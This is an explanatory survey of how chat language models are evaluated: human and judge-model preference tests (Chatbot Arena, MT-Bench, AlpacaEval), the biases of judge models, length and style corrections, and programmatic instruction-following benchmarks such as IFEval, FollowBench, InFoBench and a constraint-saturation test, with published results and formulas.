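Random disagreement makes the difference between two models look smaller. Suppose that one answer in each pair is better and that every labeler picks it with the same probability, independently of the others. An agreement rate of 73% then means that each labeler picks the better answer about 84% of the time, so even a model that was always better would win only 84% of comparisons. Under the same assumptions, a win rate of 78% means that InstructGPT's answer was better for about 92% of the prompts. This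 model is crude because labelers surely agree more about some pairs than others, but it shows why disagreement alone can't explain the result.

Preferences that labelers share are more of a concern, since they don't average out. The labelers in the main evaluation had also supplied the rankings for training, so InstructGPT might have learned their particular tastes. The separate group preferred it to GPT-3 at about the same rate, so InstructGPT's advantage was not limited to the people who had trained it. But both groups came from the same suppliers and could still have shared tastes that customers don't have.

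### What changed after ChatGPT?

OpenAI had shown that a test could be built from users' prompts, but few others could do the same, because collecting such prompts takes a working product with many users. In November 2022, OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT, a sibling of InstructGPT trained with the same methods but with conversations added to the data. The company made it free so that it could get feedback from users. According to AIwire's *OpenAI’s New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022), ChatGPT had more than a million users less than a week after launch.

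Some of those users shared their conversations on a website called ShareGPT, which gave other developers a supply of realistic requests. Developers of new chat models now also wanted to compare their models' answers with ChatGPT's, and accuracy on natural language inference was not much help with that.

Alpaca, a tuned version of Meta's LLaMA, was one of the first open models to follow. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) generated its training data with text-davinci-003 and spent less than $600 in total. Five student authors then did a blind comparison of answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 to the user-oriented Self-Instruct prompts, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89. They did not report scores on held-out academic tasks.

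The result surprised even the researchers, given how small and cheap the model was. But with 179 comparisons, the margin of error was about seven percentage points in either direction, so text-davinci-003 could have been noticeably better. The test also suited Alpaca, whose training data came from the same 175 starting tasks that GPT-3 had used to write its own instructions. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that their evaluation might be limited in scale and diversity, and reported that Alpaca made up facts more often than text-davinci-003 did. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which stopped being the capital in 1974.

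Just over two weeks later, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) presented a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA that university researchers had fine-tuned on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT. They thought the Self-Instruct prompts had become too easy, because the best chatbots answered them so well that people struggled to tell the answers apart. They had GPT-4 write harder questions and chose 80, ten in each of eight categories, such as role-play, coding and estimation problems. GPT-4 also graded the answers, as a judge model. Vicuna's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's, 638 points to 693. The announcement's title advertised "90%* ChatGPT Quality", and the asterisk led to a note calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

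LMSYS also compared how developers had evaluated these models. Its comparison lists academic benchmarks for LLaMA, evaluation by the authors for Alpaca, and assessment by GPT-4 for Vicuna. All three models came out in early 2023, so the practice changed quickly.

The small prompt sets from these projects then became part of a standard test, AlpacaEval, which compares chat models on 805 instructions. According to *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024), it includes all 252 user-oriented prompts from Self-Instruct and all 80 from Vicuna. The other 473 come from the test sets of two more chat projects, Open Assistant and Koala, and from a set that Anthropic collected to test helpfulness.

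Many of the prompts in the new tests did not come from users. Researchers wrote the Self-Instruct prompts by imagining what users might want, and GPT-4 wrote Vicuna's. Even so, most of these prompts were closer to the requests in OpenAI's data than natural language inference tasks were. They were also public and few in number, so a developer with a few hundred dollars could test a model on them, which OpenAI's private evaluation had never allowed.

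### Requests with several constraints

Customers' prompts often included explicit constraints. OpenAI's labelers found them, not counting ones about safety, in 26.3% of the prompts used to train the reward model and 28.9% of those used to check it. This is close to the 30% that Ferraz and colleagues later estimated for requests to AI assistants. InstructGPT followed constraints such as a two-paragraph limit more often than GPT-3, according to labelers' yes/no ratings.

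A ranking doesn't show whether an answer met such conditions, because a labeler may reasonably prefer a well-written answer that breaks a rule to a dull one that keeps it. The separate mark for constraints could show this, but only as a single yes or no for the whole answer, not as a count of how many constraints the model had met. While using InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues noticed that it did worse when an instruction contained several explicit constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. It also had trouble with some single constraints, such as writing a summary in a set number of sentences. They gave no figures for either problem.

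## What does a preference between two chat answers measure?

OpenAI's evaluation of InstructGPT depended on private prompts and paid labelers. In 2023, three public tests let other developers compare chat models in a similar way. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval use fixed prompts and have a language model judge the answers, while visitors to the Chatbot Arena website write the prompts and judge the answers themselves.

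### From votes and grades to scores

The university researchers who built Vicuna also developed MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with ten in each of eight categories, such as writing, mathematics and role-play. Each question has two turns, so the model must build on its first answer. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades each of the 160 answers out of 10, and the model's score is the average. In another version, GPT-4 compares two models' answers and picks the better one.

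On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any request and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad", and only then learns the models' names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, reported about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. They turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes together. On the scale that the leaderboard uses, the predicted chance that model A beats model B is:

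P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

This is the formula in InstructGPT's reward model, except that the scale is different and R is the rating of a model rather than of a single answer.

Suppose the site has only two models, A and B, and they meet 100 times. A wins 50 votes, B wins 30, and 20 are ties. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, A's win rate is 60%, and its lead is 400 × log₁₀(0.6/0.4), or about 70 points. The lead shows that voters liked A's answers more, but both models' answers could still be poor. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) counts ties this way in its analysis of Arena votes and leaves out the votes for "both are bad".

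AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. For each prompt, a judge model gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. The baseline was originally text-davinci-003. A later version used GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge.

### The case against standard benchmarks

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* argues that standard benchmarks miss much of what users value in a chat model. Users strongly preferred chat models to the pretrained models underneath them, but benchmarks such as MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, could hardly tell the two apart. The researchers supported this with scores for several versions of LLaMA:

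| Model | Fine-tuning data | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | None | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Alpaca-13B | 4.4 million tokens | 48.1 | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-7B | None | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Vicuna-7B, small set | 4.8 million tokens | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B, full set | 370 million tokens | 47.1 | 6.00 |

The 13-billion-parameter models support the argument, since their MMLU scores are almost equal but their MT-Bench scores are very different. The Vicuna models show that MT-Bench also misses some differences. Training on the full set instead of the small one raised the MMLU score by almost ten points but barely changed the MT-Bench score. The researchers concluded that a few thousand good conversations can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers, and they recommended using both kinds of test.

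They also give an example in which LLaMA and Vicuna had to name three ways that the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. LLaMA mostly repeated that the money supply would increase. Vicuna discussed interest rates, inflation and employment, and GPT-4 preferred its answer, calling it "relevant and accurate". But Vicuna wrote that the purchases might raise interest rates, which they normally lower. GPT-4 probably picked the better answer, but its preference did not guarantee that the answer was correct.

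### Do judge models agree with people?

To check GPT-4's verdicts, the MT-Bench researchers had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six models. These are the agreement rates for the first turn:

| Judges compared | Without ties | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 66% |
| Two people | 81% | 63% |
| Two random judges | 50% | 33% |

The best-known agreement rates exclude ties, which leaves out over a third of the comparisons between GPT-4's verdicts and people's. The column that includes ties also counts GPT-4's verdict as a tie if it changed when the two answers swapped places.

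GPT-4 can agree with people more often than they agree with each other if its verdicts are close to the majority view. By the same calculation as for OpenAI's labelers, if two people agree 81% of the time, a judge that always sided with the majority would agree with a random person about 89% of the time, not far above GPT-4's 85%.

Agreement also rose with the gap between the models, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to almost 100% for very unequal ones. A judge model is therefore least reliable for comparing models that rank close together on a leaderboard, which is the comparison people most need help with.

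Human preferences are also an imperfect standard. Chiang and colleagues had two graduate students, serving as experts, recheck a sample of Arena visitors' votes, using a search engine to verify facts. Visitors agreed with the experts 73% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The experts preferred GPT-4 Turbo to a small Llama 2 model 87% to 89% of the time, compared with 81% for visitors, so the visitors' votes understated GPT-4 Turbo's advantage.

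### Position, length and self-preference

The MT-Bench researchers tested whether judge models prefer whichever answer comes first. They generated pairs of very similar answers with GPT-3.5 and showed each pair in both orders. To test whether judges prefer longer answers, they took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list, which added length but no information. A judge failed if it preferred the padded version.

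| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favored the first answer | Preferred the padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 91.3% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 91.3% |

The position test was deliberately hard, since even people might struggle to choose between such similar answers. Position bias is also fairly easy to handle. A tester can ask for each verdict twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

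The evidence on whether judges favor their own answers was less clear. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favor itself, and the researchers considered their data too limited to settle the question. More recently, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) reported that judge models prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. However, a judge can favor itself without changing the ranking. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large judge the same five models, and all three ranked them in the same order.

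GPT-4 also often failed to recognize wrong answers to math questions. On ten questions, each judged in both orders, it accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. When the prompt included a reference answer that GPT-4 had worked out separately, the number fell to 3. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems on its own, but the answers it was judging misled it. Judge models have improved greatly since 2023, so these error rates are out of date.

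### Preferences and task benchmarks rank models differently

In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA separately on each of 12 datasets. They tested the resulting models on task benchmarks and on AlpacaEval, with text-davinci-003 as the baseline. These are the results for some of the datasets:

| Training data | Average answer length in the data (tokens) | MMLU | School mathematics | AlpacaEval win rate |
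|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN V2, a later FLAN collection | 31 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 3.2 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 39 | 49.7 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Worked reasoning examples | 53 | 44.2 | 40.0 | 6.0 |
| Alpaca | 65 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 21.9 |
| Alpaca's prompts with GPT-4's answers | 162 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 63.1 |
| Open Assistant | 213 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 58.1 |
| ShareGPT | 358 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 70.5 |

The model trained on FLAN V2 had the highest MMLU score and the lowest win rate. The model trained on worked reasoning solved more than twice as many math problems as the one trained on GPT-4's answers, but its win rate was less than a tenth as high.

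Part of this difference is deserved, since an answer of about 30 tokens is too short to be a good travel plan. But the win rates also correlated at 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in a model's answers. Wang and colleagues doubt that token counts alone explain GPT-4's preferences, but the correlation makes it hard to tell how much of a high win rate comes from better content and how much from longer, more varied text.

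Human raters also judged whether each answer was acceptable on its own, meaning that it answered the request without significant errors or repetition. On AlpacaEval, a 7-billion-parameter model trained partly on GPT models' answers had scored 48.6%, while a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human-written data had scored 43.4%. On 332 of the same prompts, the raters found the larger model's answers acceptable more often. A model can therefore win more comparisons even when more of its answers are unacceptable.

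### How far does length control help?

On the original AlpacaEval, a model could gain a lot just by writing more. Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to be either concise or detailed, and its win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(m preferred to b) = σ[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ]

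The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns a number into a probability. The first term compares the tested model m with the baseline b. The second is the effect of the length difference ΔL, which is divided by its standard deviation s. Because tanh levels off, a huge difference counts for little more than a large one. The third term accounts for the difficulty γₓ of prompt x. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set ΔL to zero and average the predictions over all the prompts to estimate what the win rate would be if the two models' answers were equally long.

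With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena increased from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that GPT-4's judgments had favored longer answers more than those of Arena's voters, although the increase was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.07).

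Answering concisely still lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by about eight points, perhaps because the shorter answers left out useful material. Developers could also exploit the correction by truncating most of a model's bad answers to a few characters, so that the regression would attribute the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty to limit this, but truncation still raised one model's win rate from 3.7% to 12.2%.

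Length control also can't replace a check on a word limit. If a user asks for at most 100 words, a 300-word answer should lose because of its length. The regression corrects for the judge's general bias toward long answers, but it has no term for the length the user requested.

Arena's voters are influenced by style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added answer length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages to the Bradley-Terry model. Length had by far the largest effect. With these controls, GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth to eleventh place and Grok-2-mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. LMSYS cautions that good answers may also tend to be longer, for instance because they show their reasoning, so the adjustment may remove some real quality along with the style.

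### Style against substance

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a test in which a judge model compares answers to 500 prompts with a baseline's answers. They asked four judge models for an overall verdict and separate verdicts on five qualities, then computed how closely each quality followed the overall score across the tested models:

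| Quality | Average correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The striking figure for style doesn't prove that style decided the verdicts. A judge might have rated an answer's style higher because it had already picked that answer as the winner. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a review of judge models, notes that they often conflate separate qualities, such as fluency and relevance.

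Feuer and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They altered one model's answers and had them judged again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%, making the answers as concise as possible lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. The changes were not of equal size, since sarcasm affected the whole answer and the factual error only part of it. The judge was also GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger model might have caught more errors. Even so, the judge penalized sarcasm far more than an important factual error, and many users would disagree with that ranking.

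Arena-Hard's developers don't seem to have replied directly, but the benchmark's official setup now includes style control, as Yorke (2026) notes in *Behind Aggregate Scores*. Style control may reduce the influence of length and formatting, but it isn't designed to make a judge notice factual errors.

Surface features can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that a predictor given only an answer's surface form reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in public datasets for validating judges.

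### How reliable is a single verdict?

Yorke used GPT-4.1 to judge the same two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts, then repeated the run without changing anything. The overall score moved by only about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. Most of these changes cancelled out because similar numbers of them favored each model.

Changing the judge altered many more outcomes than an identical rerun did. When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash in an earlier run, the score moved by 0.18 points, but 38.3% of the outcomes changed. Telling the judge to put accuracy first lowered the score by only half a point and changed 26.9% of the outcomes, not many more than the rerun. The experiment covered only one pair of models, but it shows that the overall score can stay nearly the same while many individual verdicts change. A judge may be good enough to compare two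 models overall and still be unreliable for deciding whether a particular answer is better.

Small changes in the total can also change a model's rank when scores are close. In three identical runs, GPT-4.1 mini placed 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models. Scores at the top of Arena's own rankings are similarly close. According to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly report on the rankings, the leading model had 1527 points on November 23, 2026, and the seventh had 1503. Under the rating formula, the leader would win only about 53% of votes between the two.

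These small differences matter commercially. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, June 2026) reported that every major AI lab used the leaderboard and that Arena's paid evaluations were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. In September 2026, Arena also began to separate some of the qualities that a vote combines by launching a leaderboard that takes factuality into account as well as human preference.

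### What a win can hide

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" acknowledges that its score combines accuracy, relevance and creativity. The score also reflects how well an answer follows the request, as the rankings by OpenAI's labelers did. A judge could reasonably prefer a lively rewrite of the Hawaii post with two sentences that start with "The" to a dull one that starts every sentence with A. The result would be counted as an ordinary win, with no record that the model had broken the only rule in the prompt.

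A preference can capture useful information beyond whether an answer follows the instructions. A program can confirm that every sentence in a post starts with A, but not whether anyone would enjoy reading it. People also differ in how much they care about a broken rule, and an overall preference lets them decide how much it counts. But a developer can be misled by treating a rising win rate as evidence that a model follows instructions better.

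Feuer and colleagues found that the two can come apart in training. They took three fine-tuned models and trained them further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They then compared the models' Arena-Hard scores with their average scores on a group of instruction-following benchmarks that have known correct answers:

| Original training data | Arena-Hard, before and after | Instruction following, before and after |
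|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 43.8 → 44.5 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 41.4 → 39.4 |

Each instruction-following score has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so any of those changes could be noise. But two of the three Arena-Hard scores more than doubled. Feuer and colleagues tested small models and didn't count how many winning answers broke a rule. Still, their experiment shows that a model can become much more appealing to a judge without getting measurably better at following instructions. They therefore called for narrower tests of particular qualities, such as IFEval for instruction following.

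## How are explicit constraints checked?

A short program can check whether an answer kept to a word limit, which an overall preference doesn't show. Zhou and colleagues built IFEval entirely from constraints that can be checked this way. They considered human grading slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and grading by a model only as trustworthy as that model. They also pointed out that some instructions, such as a request for "a funny tone", are too vague for anyone to check reliably.

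Swaroop Mishra, a co-author of IFEval, earlier led the work on the original Natural Instructions, which included constraints but didn't check them separately. IFEval scores only the constraints.

### IFEval's constraints and prompts

The benchmark has 25 types of constraint in nine groups:

| Group | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Keywords | Include certain words; avoid certain words; use a word a set number of times; use a letter a set number of times |
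| Language | Write the whole answer in a given language |
| Length | A number of words; of sentences; of paragraphs; of paragraphs, one of which starts with a given word |
| Content | Add a postscript; include placeholders in square brackets, such as [address] |
| Format | An exact number of bullet points; a title in double angle brackets; a minimum number of highlighted passages; a number of labelled sections; JSON, a structured data format; one of several listed answers |
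| Combination | Repeat the request before answering it; give two different answers, separated by six asterisks |
| Letter case | All capitals; all lower case; a limit on the number of words in capitals |
| Start and end | Finish with an exact phrase; put the whole answer in quotation marks |
| Punctuation | Use no commas |

Zhou and colleagues chose constraints that they thought were either easy to verify or common in real applications, so some are easy to verify but not common. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the limit on how many words can be in capitals as an example of a rule with little relevance to real use.

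The researchers produced the prompts in four steps:

1. They added one to three randomly chosen constraints to the end of each base prompt, such as a request for an essay.
2. They used a language model to find illogical combinations, and removed them. A request for five paragraphs in under 20 words, for example, makes little sense.
3. They used a language model again to rephrase each prompt, so that the test would not depend on one way of wording a constraint.
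4. They checked and edited the rephrased prompts by hand.

This left 541 prompts. Both the wording and the numbers in the constraints vary, so one prompt might ask for 450 to 500 words and another for 350 to 400. Each type of constraint has its own program, which takes these details as settings and returns true or false. For the ban on commas, the program only checks whether the response contains a comma.

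### Strict and loose scoring

Even a simple check can reject a response that would satisfy most users. Suppose a user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model puts "I do like the cake" in bold. Chat models commonly format text in Markdown, which marks bold text with two asterisks on each side. A program that searches for the exact phrase will find asterisks in the middle of it and count the constraint as broken.

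Strict scoring accepts this kind of mistake and checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring checks eight versions of the answer and counts the constraint as met if any of them passes:

- the original answer
- the answer without the asterisks that mark bold or italic text
- the answer without its first line, which may be an introduction such as "Sure, here it is:"
- the answer without its last line, which may be something like "Hope it helps."
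- three versions that each combine two of these changes
- one version with all three changes

Loose scoring can pass an answer that breaks its constraint. If the limit is 100 words and the model writes 105, the answer passes as long as its first line has at least five words, because one of the eight versions it checks leaves that line out. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose score as a supplement to the strict one.

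### Prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy

IFEval reports two kinds of accuracy. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the answer meets every constraint. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of constraints, counted across all prompts, that the model meets. For example, if a test has one prompt with a single constraint and another with three, a model that meets the single constraint and two of the three has a prompt-level accuracy of 50% and an instruction-level accuracy of 75%.

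With strict and loose versions of each, there are four scores. These were the first results, from 2023:

| Model | Prompt-level, strict | Prompt-level, loose | Instruction-level, strict | Instruction-level, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.89 | 79.30 | 83.57 | 85.37 |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.07 | 46.95 | 55.76 | 59.11 |

PaLM 2 S was a small version of Google's model at the time, and Zhou and colleagues warn against comparing it directly with GPT-4. Loose scoring, which forgives stray asterisks and polite opening lines, turned only about a tenth of GPT-4's prompt-level failures into passes, and a smaller share of PaLM 2 S's, so these extras did not cause most of the failures.

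The two kinds of accuracy also give a hint about how failures are distributed. About 56.4% of the prompts have one constraint, 33.1% have two and 10.5% have three, which fits the average of 1.54 that Purpura and colleagues report. Suppose that a model meets every constraint with the same probability p, and that failing one constraint makes it no more or less likely to fail another. Its expected prompt-level accuracy is then:

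0.564p + 0.331p² + 0.105p³

For GPT-4, p is 0.8357 and the formula gives 76.4%, close to the observed 76.89%. For PaLM 2 S, p is 0.5576 and the formula gives 43.6%, compared with an observed 43.07%.

These results are consistent with independent failures but don't prove independence. More than half of the prompts have only one constraint and so provide no evidence either way. If GPT-4 had always met either all or none of a prompt's constraints, its prompt-level accuracy would have been about 83.6%. If it had never failed two in the same prompt, the figure would have been about 74.7%. That range is only nine points wide, and a score based on 541 prompts has a margin of error of about ±3.5 points. The formula also assumes that all constraints are equally difficult, which they aren't.

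### The same checks on other requests

IFEval's programs don't depend on the rest of the prompt, so other researchers can attach the constraints to new requests. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, using requests in which real users had told a model to act in a role, such as a cardiologist. They wrote each request with and without the role and attached the same constraints to both versions.

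Assigning a role lowered strict accuracy in all eight models tested, including drops of 17 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 for GPT-5.4 and 30 for Llama 3.3 70B. In one example, a model acting as a cardiologist used an ordinary heading instead of the required title in double angle brackets. For most of the models, the role also made the answers more expert, according to a judge model. A model that does well on plain requests may therefore do worse on the same constraints when the prompt also assigns a role.

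### Grading constraints that code can't check

A program can count the sentences in a poem but can't easily check whether the poem is suitable for children. Two benchmarks from about the same time as IFEval use a judge model to check specific requirements like this one, rather than to choose the better of two answers.

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) makes requests harder by adding one constraint at a time, up to five. One series starts with a request to recommend five films. At level 1 the films must be Chinese, and at level 2 they must also have come out before 1990. The benchmark has 820 instructions, with constraints on content, style, format, background information about the user's situation, and examples that the model should imitate. Programs grade the responses to instructions that have definite answers. For the others, GPT-4 identifies each added constraint and then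 judges, yes or no, whether the response meets it.

The prompt also included the earlier, simpler versions of the request, which made it easier for GPT-4 to identify what each step had added. On 100 sampled cases, its verdicts matched the majority verdict of three human experts 88% of the time, compared with 79% when the prompt included only the final version. Agreement was only 67% when the researchers instead asked GPT-4 to rate overall quality out of 10 and counted any rating above 5 as meeting every constraint. The cutoff was arbitrary, but this is more evidence that a general quality rating is a poor substitute for checking the constraints.

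FollowBench's "hard" and "soft" satisfaction rates correspond to prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy. It also counts how many levels in a row a model completes, starting from level 1. A model that succeeds at levels 1, 2 and 4 but fails at level 3 scores 2. These are some of the results from 2023:

| Model | All constraints met, level 1 | All constraints met, level 5 | Single constraints met, level 5 | Average consecutive levels |
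|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.7% | 61.9% | 72.3% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.3% | 53.2% | 67.1% | 2.9 |
| Vicuna-13B | 71.2% | 34.0% | 53.6% | 2.1 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 60.9% | 21.4% | 45.0% | 1.6 |

Failures here were clearly not independent. GPT-4 met 72.3% of the individual constraints at level 5. If failures were independent, it would have met all five only about 20% of the time, but it did so 61.9% of the time. The scores average over categories of very different difficulty, which probably explains part of the gap. In the category based on examples, each level adds another misleading example to the prompt, but there is still only one answer to get right or wrong. The judge also gives all its verdicts on an answer in a single reply, so one verdict may influence the next. How failures combine therefore depends on the constraints and how they are graded, and IFEval's near-independence isn't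 a general rule.

Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, instead broke each request down into yes/no questions. One request calls for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each labelled with the word "CUSTOMER" and a number, followed by a two-sentence summary. It has eight questions, including these:

- Does the text include hotel reviews?
- Is each review just one sentence long?
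- Are five of the reviews positive and five negative?
- Does the summary capture the overall sentiment and key points?

The first question is about the task itself rather than a constraint on it. Grading is strict, so if just one review has two sentences, the answer to the second question is no. A model's score, the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio, is the share of all questions answered yes:

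DRFR = Σ rᵢⱼ / Σ mᵢ

Here rᵢⱼ is 1 if the answer to request i meets its jth requirement and 0 otherwise, and mᵢ is the number of requirements in that request. An answer that satisfies seven of the eight hotel questions adds seven to the top of the fraction and eight to the bottom. Like instruction-level accuracy, the ratio gives more weight to requests with more requirements.

InFoBench has 500 requests and 2,250 questions. It reuses the 252 user-oriented requests from Self-Instruct as an easy set, with fewer than three questions each, and adds 248 harder ones with more than six each. On a sample of 50 requests, three experts agreed more about which of two answers was better when they scored the answers with the questions (kappa 0.53) than when they rated them from 1 to 5 (kappa 0.28).

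The researchers then compared other graders with the experts' majority verdicts on the same 50 requests:

| Graders | Accuracy | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Taken as correct | $1,416 | 24 hours |
| Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk | 84% | $187.50 | 36 hours |
| GPT-4 | 89% | $19.40 | 1 hour |

Qin and colleagues therefore used GPT-4 to grade the full benchmark. A newer version of GPT-4 came first with 89.4%, GPT-3.5 scored 86.7%, Claude 2.1 scored 86.4%, and Vicuna-13B came last with 78.4%. The judge's 11% error rate is about as high as the leading model's failure rate, so the small gaps between the top models are weak evidence for which one is best. All six models did worst on constraints about numbers and language, such as a set length or a particular dialect. A program can check many of the numerical constraints more reliably than a judge can.

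### How many constraints can a model follow at once?

IFEval prompts contain at most three constraints, so they do not test how models handle more. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) introduced the Constraint Saturation Evaluation, which gives models between one and 12 constraints at once. The evaluation has 36 types of constraint, all checked by programs, and Vasileva used it to test 15 models on 4,527 prompts.

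A prompt with four constraints might ask for a short essay on renewable energy that never uses the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, contains no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Such an essay is possible but very awkward to write, since it can't use the words "renewable" or "energy". A program rejects impossible combinations. With 12 constraints, it rejects about 98% of the random combinations, so the remaining prompts are less varied.

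Vasileva summarizes each model's results with its compositional half-life, the smallest number of constraints at which fewer than half of its answers meet all of them. A half-life of 7 means that a model still complied fully at least half the time with six constraints, but not with seven. The table also gives the share of individual constraints that some of the models met:

| Model | 1 constraint | 6 constraints | 12 constraints | Half-life |
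|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 85.8% | 53.0% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 78.0% | 37.2% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 45.9% | 17.9% | 4 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 80.3% | 65.0% | 23.5% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 13.7% | 11.6% | 3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 44.8% | 36.3% | 2 |
| Grok 4.1 | 54.9% | 44.3% | 34.3% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4% | 13.1% | 11.8% | 1 |

Twelve of the 15 models had a half-life of three or less, but they wouldn't necessarily fail most ordinary requests with three constraints. In 2023, GPT-4 met all five constraints on FollowBench 61.9% of the time, but those were requirements like naming Chinese films, whereas Vasileva's include alternating long and short sentences and never repeating a word. A half-life is useful for comparing models on the same test, but it doesn't show how many constraints a user can safely include in a prompt.

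The results also depend on how many tokens a model may produce. Some reasoning models scored low partly because they used so many tokens on reasoning that they ran out before finishing the answer. With a higher limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro's half-life rose from 3 to 5. Claude 4.7 Opus moved from tenth place to second when its limit increased from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens.

Vasileva explains the decline mainly by multiplication. If a model meets each constraint 90% of the time and its failures are independent, it will meet all seven constraints only about 48% of the time. To test for independence, she measured how often pairs of constraints failed together. The average correlation was 0.067, so she concluded that failures are nearly independent.

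Failures on most pairs of constraints are roughly independent, but small correlations add up over many constraints. With eight constraints, the 15 models' own success rates on single constraints imply that about 1.5% of answers would meet all eight if failures were independent, but 5.7% did. Claude 4.7 Opus met 80.2% of single constraints in prompts with five, which implies full compliance 33% of the time, but its half-life shows that it complied fully at least half the time. Multiplying single-constraint success rates therefore explains why full compliance falls so much faster than single-constraint accuracy, but it overestimates the fall.

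Some failures occur together because they have the same cause. An answer with the wrong number of sentences breaks every constraint that depends on that number. A refusal can also break many constraints at once. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the feasible prompts they failed.

As more constraints were added, compliance with structural ones, such as the number of paragraphs, also fell about twice as fast as compliance with those on particular words or letters. Over the whole test, models obeyed a ban on a particular word 89.7% of the time. They obeyed a rule against repeating any word only 28.4% of the time, though their answers scored 78.6% when partial credit was given. Avoiding every repetition is harder because it requires keeping track of the entire answer, while avoiding one word takes little attention.

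Vasileva tried three ways of improving the results, each on three models. Telling the models to plan first had no consistent effect. Having them check and revise their answers, or giving them five attempts and counting any success, raised the half-life by one or two at most. Five attempts helped only about two-fifths as much as five independent attempts would have, because the models tended to fail the same prompts again.

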